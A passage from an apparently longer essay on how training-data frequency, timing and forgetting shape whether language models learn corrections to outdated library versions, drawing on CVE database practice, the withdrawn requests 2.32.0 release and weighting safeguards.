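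For ordinary facts and passages, though, the size of the corpus matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions at random, with up to 256 copies of each. With the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus remembered the text less well.

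The timing of the copies also affected memorisation. The finished one-billion-parameter model hadn't memorised the copies when they all came in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

Forgetting could explain why number matters in some experiments and share in others. Suppose each copy of a text leaves a trace of size 1 in the model, and further training on $\tau$ tokens shrinks it to about 37% of its size (a factor of $1/e$). If $m$ copies are spread evenly over $D$ tokens of training, the total trace at the end is

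$$S = \frac{m\tau}{D}\left(1 - e^{-D/\tau}\right).$$

When forgetting is slow ($\tau$ much larger than $D$), this is close to $m$, so only the number of copies matters. When forgetting is fast, it is close to $m\tau/D$, so the copies' share of the corpus matters. A behaviour that nothing contradicts may fade slowly because little of the later text pushes the model away from it. The formula is a simplification, since learning rates change during training and the model learns less from a tenth copy than from the first.

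If $n$ outdated copies are spread over the same training run and fade at the same rate, their trace is the same expression with $n$ in place of $m$. $D$ and $\tau$ cancel out, so the ratio of the two traces is $m/n$. Adding a trillion tokens of unrelated text would weaken the model's memory of both answers but leave the correction just as far behind. As in the frequency formula, the outcome depends on the number of corrections per outdated copy.

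A correction's share of the training data can still determine whether the model learns it at all, as the thresholds in mixing ratios suggested. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes another threshold. Early in training, models asked to compare two entities tended to choose the one they had seen more often, regardless of which answer was right. They learned the correct method only if examples of the task were common enough, and never learned it when those examples made up 0.01% of the data.

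Conflicting statements in the training data may also make a model harder to correct after training. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested three models by giving them passages containing a changed answer. Llama 2 switched to the new answer in 78% of cases for facts with no recorded edits in the database Wikidata, but in only 61% for facts edited more than once. The other two models showed similar gaps. All three had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and the number of edits is only a rough guide to conflicts in the training data. But the result supports the worry that years of outdated text can interfere with an assistant's answer even when it has found the right page.

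### An experiment that would settle it

In a real corpus, advisories are rare, formal, recent and official all at once, so no count of existing documents can separate these properties. Random insertion, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, could separate them. Researchers would invent several thousand software libraries, write documents that recommend an old and a new release of each, and assign the properties at random:

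| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of corrections | 4, 16 or 64 |
| Outdated copies per correction | 1, 4, 16 or 64 |
| Style of the corrections | Formal notice or casual post |
| Source they name | Maintainers or an unknown user |
| Date they give | Later or earlier than the outdated copies |

Testing all 96 combinations with 50 libraries each would take 4,800 libraries and about three million documents. At 100 tokens per document, these would make up 0.3% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that repeated text can seriously harm a model's general performance when it exceeds 3% of the corpus, a much larger share.

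One training run would test every combination, and each comparison of styles, sources or dates would have 2,400 libraries on each side. A second run with the same documents in 500 billion tokens would separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of their share of the training data, because the share would fall to a fifth while the number stayed the same. A third run could move the corrections to the end of training, to separate the effect of the date written in a document from the effect of when the model reads it.

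The researchers should measure the probability of every release that the documents mention, not just one old and one new, and should test the models both in questions and in dependency files. If $p$ is the corrected release's share of that probability, they could fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\log\frac{m}{n} + c\log m + d\log D + s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + s_3x_3,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1 for formal style, an official source and a later date, and 0 otherwise. Pure frequency matching predicts that $b$ is 1 and everything else is zero. If the number of corrections has an effect of its own, $c$ will be positive, and if what matters is really their share of the corpus, $d$ will be close to $-c$.

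Whether a model favours true statements needs a separate test, because nothing outside the documents makes one release of an invented library safer than another. For half of the libraries, some documents could show the old release failing a check that the new one passes. If the model adopted the correction no more often for those libraries, developers would have little reason to expect training to favour a correction because it is right.

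The fitted numbers would also put the effects of style, source and date on the same scale as extra copies. When $b$ is 1, an effect of size $s$ is equivalent to multiplying the number of corrections by $e^s$. A factor of 1.5 for formal style would hardly matter against a million outdated files. If cleaning had removed 99% of those files, a factor of 200 for naming the maintainers would make the model as likely to give the corrected answer as the old one, even with only 50 corrections.

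## Whose corrections to trust, and what to do when they are wrong

A pipeline can give corrections extra weight only if someone has identified which documents are corrections. For software, a developer would mostly take corrections from public vulnerability databases, which also contain mistakes and outdated advice.

### How a vulnerability record is made

A flaw in Flask, a Python framework for building websites, entered the CVE catalogue in a typical way. GitHub, one of many organisations that can assign CVE numbers, reserved one for the flaw on 18 February 2026 and published the record three days later, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026). The US agency CISA sponsors the catalogue, and the non-profit MITRE maintains it. It had 321 entries in 1999 and now has over 300,000, according to Rijo (2026), in *CVE*.

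Within an hour, the record also appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which belongs to the US standards agency NIST. Analysts there add a severity score, the type of weakness, the affected products and links to references (US Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026). CISA runs a programme that does much of the same work. NIST and CISA had both processed the Flask record by 24 February.

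OSV converts CVE records automatically, which can introduce errors. The text of OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026) describes Flask 3.1.2 and below as vulnerable, but the list of affected versions stops at 2.2.0. A pipeline that read only the list would treat 3.1.2 as safe. Wang and colleagues used only the records that OSV files under PyPI, so this gap probably didn't affect PinTrace.

The databases also disagree about how serious a flaw is. The Flask record gives 2.3 out of 10, or low. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026) lists 4.3, or medium, under an older version of the same scoring system. The inspector general's office had its own specialists score 69 flaws twice, independently, and the two sets of ratings matched completely for only eight flaws. That figure overstates the disagreement, because each score combines eight separate ratings, and two people who agree on each rating 77% of the time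 would match on all eight only about 12% of the time. A pipeline that set its weights by severity would still inherit this noise.

### More records than anyone can check

The number of new CVE records has more than doubled in a year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news report, cites two trackers. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. The CVE programme can mark a record as disputed or withdraw it, but totals like these don't show how often it does.

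NIST had fallen behind well before this. The NVD's backlog of unprocessed records grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that the agency decided in April 2026 to process only the most critical flaws. NIST moved the backlog from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped calculating its own severity score when the submitter provides one, according to SecurityWeek, so developers can now count on fewer second opinions. NIST had warned the inspector general that submitters' scores may be biased, though it offered no evidence.

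Treating every record equally would also take a lot of tokens. The smallest plan in the earlier token budget took 9.5 million tokens per flaw. At that rate, covering 100,222 flaws would take about 950 billion tokens, or nearly 9% of an 11-trillion-token corpus. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and covering only those would take about 13 billion tokens. But Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted only 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, far fewer than VulnCheck's percentage implies.

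### A correction that lasted less than two days

The advisory for `requests` was right about the flaw, but its recommended release soon turned out to be a bad choice:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | The advisory recommends 2.32.0 |
| 21 May 2024 | Ubuntu adds the fix to its own package of 2.31.0 |
| 22 May 2024 | Ubuntu removes the fix again |
| 10 June 2025 | Release 2.32.4 fixes a different flaw |
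| 25 March 2026 | A new CVE covers 2.32.4 |
| 28 October 2026 | OSV updates its record, which still names 2.32.0 as the fix |

Ubuntu's package history on Launchpad (2024) explains the reversal. The fix had broken other packages, such as Docker, and the maintainers of `requests` had withdrawn their release. Safety's *PyPI*, an entry in a commercial database, notes that the maintainers also withdrew version 2.32.1. The text of the OSV record mentions neither withdrawal.

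A withdrawn release stays on PyPI, and the installer still fetches it if a project specifies exactly that version. A model that had learned to write `requests==2.32.0` would therefore bypass the withdrawal.

The warning against Requests 2.31.0 is still correct, but the advice about what to install instead has changed repeatedly. A developer could train a model on the warning and have it look up which release to install. A new flaw isn't always a reason to switch releases. The one in 2.32.4, for example, doesn't affect standard use of the library, according to the advisory text in VersionEye's *Python/requests/2.32.4*.

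### How often there is no safe release nearby

Even an accurate record may not lead to an easy replacement. Wang and colleagues found 1,289 distinct vulnerable library versions, and only 63 had a CVE-free release in the same major series, such as 2.x. For the other 95.11%, a rule like "use the next patch" would replace one flagged release with another. Yet 91.33% of the libraries had a CVE-free release in at least one major series.

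Part of the problem comes from counting every CVE alike. The Flask flaw affects every version up to 3.1.2, so one CVE with a score of 2.3 leaves no CVE-free release in the 2.x series. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026), a site is at risk only if several conditions hold at once, including a caching proxy (a server that keeps copies of pages) in front of the application. Many Flask programs don't meet all of these conditions.

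Depending on the model, 25% to 37% of the vulnerable versions had no flaw rated high or critical. A rule that ignored lesser flaws would clear those versions. It would probably also increase the number of acceptable releases for the rest, but the published totals don't show by how many.

The data's dates seem to have mattered too. Wang and colleagues apparently treated Flask 3.1.2 and Django 6.0.1 as the newest releases, yet their vulnerability data included flaws that the maintainers had already fixed in 3.1.3 and 6.0.2. Their list of releases therefore looks slightly older than their list of flaws, which would hide the newest fixes. Django fixed six flaws at once in 6.0.2, 5.2.11 and 4.2.28, so users of all three series could get the fixes without switching to another.

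The 95% figure may overstate how often a developer would have to change major series, because it counts each pin once, however often models wrote it. Five vulnerable pins each appeared in the results of at least nine of the ten models, and at least three of those five (requests 2.31.0, Django 6.0.1 and Flask 3.1.2) had a fixed release in the same major series by the end of February 2026.

But these fixes soon go out of date. A month later, Django replaced its three releases with 6.0.3, 5.2.12 and 4.2.29, again for security reasons. "Use the newest supported release in your series" is a better rule than "use the next patch", although it requires a lookup and doesn't help anyone on Flask 2.x.

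### A warning that named no algorithm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and named no algorithm, so developers received an important correction that didn't identify what it was correcting.

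They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

Government warnings three days earlier had been harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two of them. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

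A training pipeline can't remove the outdated copies, because the public doesn't know which code is outdated. Existing programs are full of older methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and the companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect either. Deleting all of that code would also make a model worse at helping people migrate, since migration involves reading old programs, opening old files and checking old signatures.

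Some changes to the training data make sense whichever algorithm turns out to be weak. A developer could add accurate guides and tested code for the NIST standards, and programs that let an operator switch algorithms without a rewrite. The developer could also add the companies' statement, with its date, so that a model can explain what they announced. None of these additions should teach a model to say that a particular older algorithm is broken.

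Favouring everything labelled "post-quantum" would be a mistake. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack in July that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. Using NIST's list of finished standards would have kept a pipeline from promoting HAWK on the strength of its label.

Outsiders could also check the July claim. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The December statement includes nothing that outsiders can run. Two separate discoveries are better evidence than one, but the companies published a single statement after consulting the same government about what to disclose. Secrecy may well protect the public, but it limits how specifically developers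 can responsibly change the training data.

### What a strong weight does to a mistake

The case for strong weights is that true corrections hardly register without them. With 50 corrections and a million outdated copies, the corrected answer needed a weight of 380,000 to reach a probability of 95%. But suppose that one of the 50 recommends the wrong release. Unweighted, that release has a probability of about one in a million. With the weight, its probability becomes

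$$\frac{380{,}000}{50 \times 380{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000} = 1.9\%.$$

A developer might accept that, since the other 49 documents still dominate. But databases copy from one another, so a mistake in an advisory usually spreads to other documents. If all 50 repeat it, the model gives the wrong release 95% of the time.

Forgers benefit in the same way. One false document in the weighted set counts as much as 380,000 ordinary ones, so forgers have far more reason to get one in. A forged warning about an obscure library might work even without the extra weight, because little else in the corpus would contradict it.

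Cleaning the corpus can amplify mistakes too. If a pipeline had replaced 990,000 copies of `requests==2.31.0` as soon as the advisory came out, it would have written a release that was later withdrawn into all of them.

Collecting more corrections that people wrote independently is safer. Real projects that have upgraded are especially useful, because their owners had a chance to notice if the new release broke something. A forger would also have to imitate many projects instead of one advisory. The drawback is that few projects will have upgraded in the first days after a disclosure.

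### Comparing the safeguards

**Agreement between sources** helps only if they can make different mistakes. Suppose three databases are each wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.0008% of the time. If half of each database's errors come from a record that all three copied, that rises to at least 1%. OSV generates its `requests` entry from the CVE record, so the agreement between OSV and CVE on 2.32.0 added almost no evidence. PyPI's withdrawal notice and Ubuntu's package history were much better checks because they reflected what happened when people used the fix.

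Expiry dates make more sense for recommendations than for warnings. Django's recommendation held for about a month, while requests 2.32.4 had no listed flaw for about nine and a half months. A database can drop an expired recommendation the same day, but a trained model will keep giving it. Four of the PinTrace models came out 7 to 13 months after their published cutoffs, so a one-month recommendation would have expired before any of them was released.

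**Reversible changes** limit how long a mistake lasts. Ubuntu removed the faulty fix about 20 hours after adding it. Developers can delete a bad entry from a retrieval system just as quickly, and they can remove a correction that they added as a separate set of fine-tuned weights. A correction made in pretraining is much harder to undo. At a minimum, the pipeline should keep the original files and a log of every replacement, so the next training run can leave the mistake out. People who have already downloaded the model will still have the old weights.

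Tests before release could have caught the problem with requests 2.32.0, since it broke other software. A pipeline can automatically check that a recommended release exists, that its maintainers haven't withdrawn it, and that programs which depend on it still work. After training, the developer can test whether the model uses the correction in code and whether its answers about other libraries have changed. But these tests provide little evidence about whether a security claim is true. A forged warning could steer users from a good release to another that also works, and every test would pass. To catch the forgery, the developer would need evidence about who wrote the warning, or someone to try to reproduce the flaw.

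Reviewers can't examine 100,000 records a year, so it seems sensible to run the automatic checks on all of them and save human review for the corrections that would receive the largest weights or change the most files.

### Users who have to keep old versions

The version number alone doesn't always show whether a program is vulnerable. Ubuntu's patched package was still based on `requests` 2.31.0, so two computers could briefly have the same version of the library when only one had the fix. Older versions can even have a fix that newer ones lack. A table from Freexian, a company that supports old releases of the operating system Debian, shows that Debian's packages of `requests` 2.4.3, 2.12.4 and 2.21.0 had a fix for a 2023 flaw, while the newer packages of 2.25.1 and 2.28.1 still didn't.

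A good correction for these users includes which packages it covers and what to do if upgrading is impossible. In the `requests` flaw, the certificate check stays off only while the connection remains in use, so someone who can't upgrade can close the session after an unchecked request and open a new one. If a pipeline reduces the advisory to a new version number, the model may never learn this workaround.

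Support for old versions also ends. According to daily.dev's summary, *Django security releases issued*, the final notice for Django 4.2 came with release 4.2.30 and urged users to move to 5.2 or later. Someone who has to stay on 4.2 for another year still needs to know that 4.2.30 is much safer than 4.2.0, and a model can explain that only if its training data still includes the old series.
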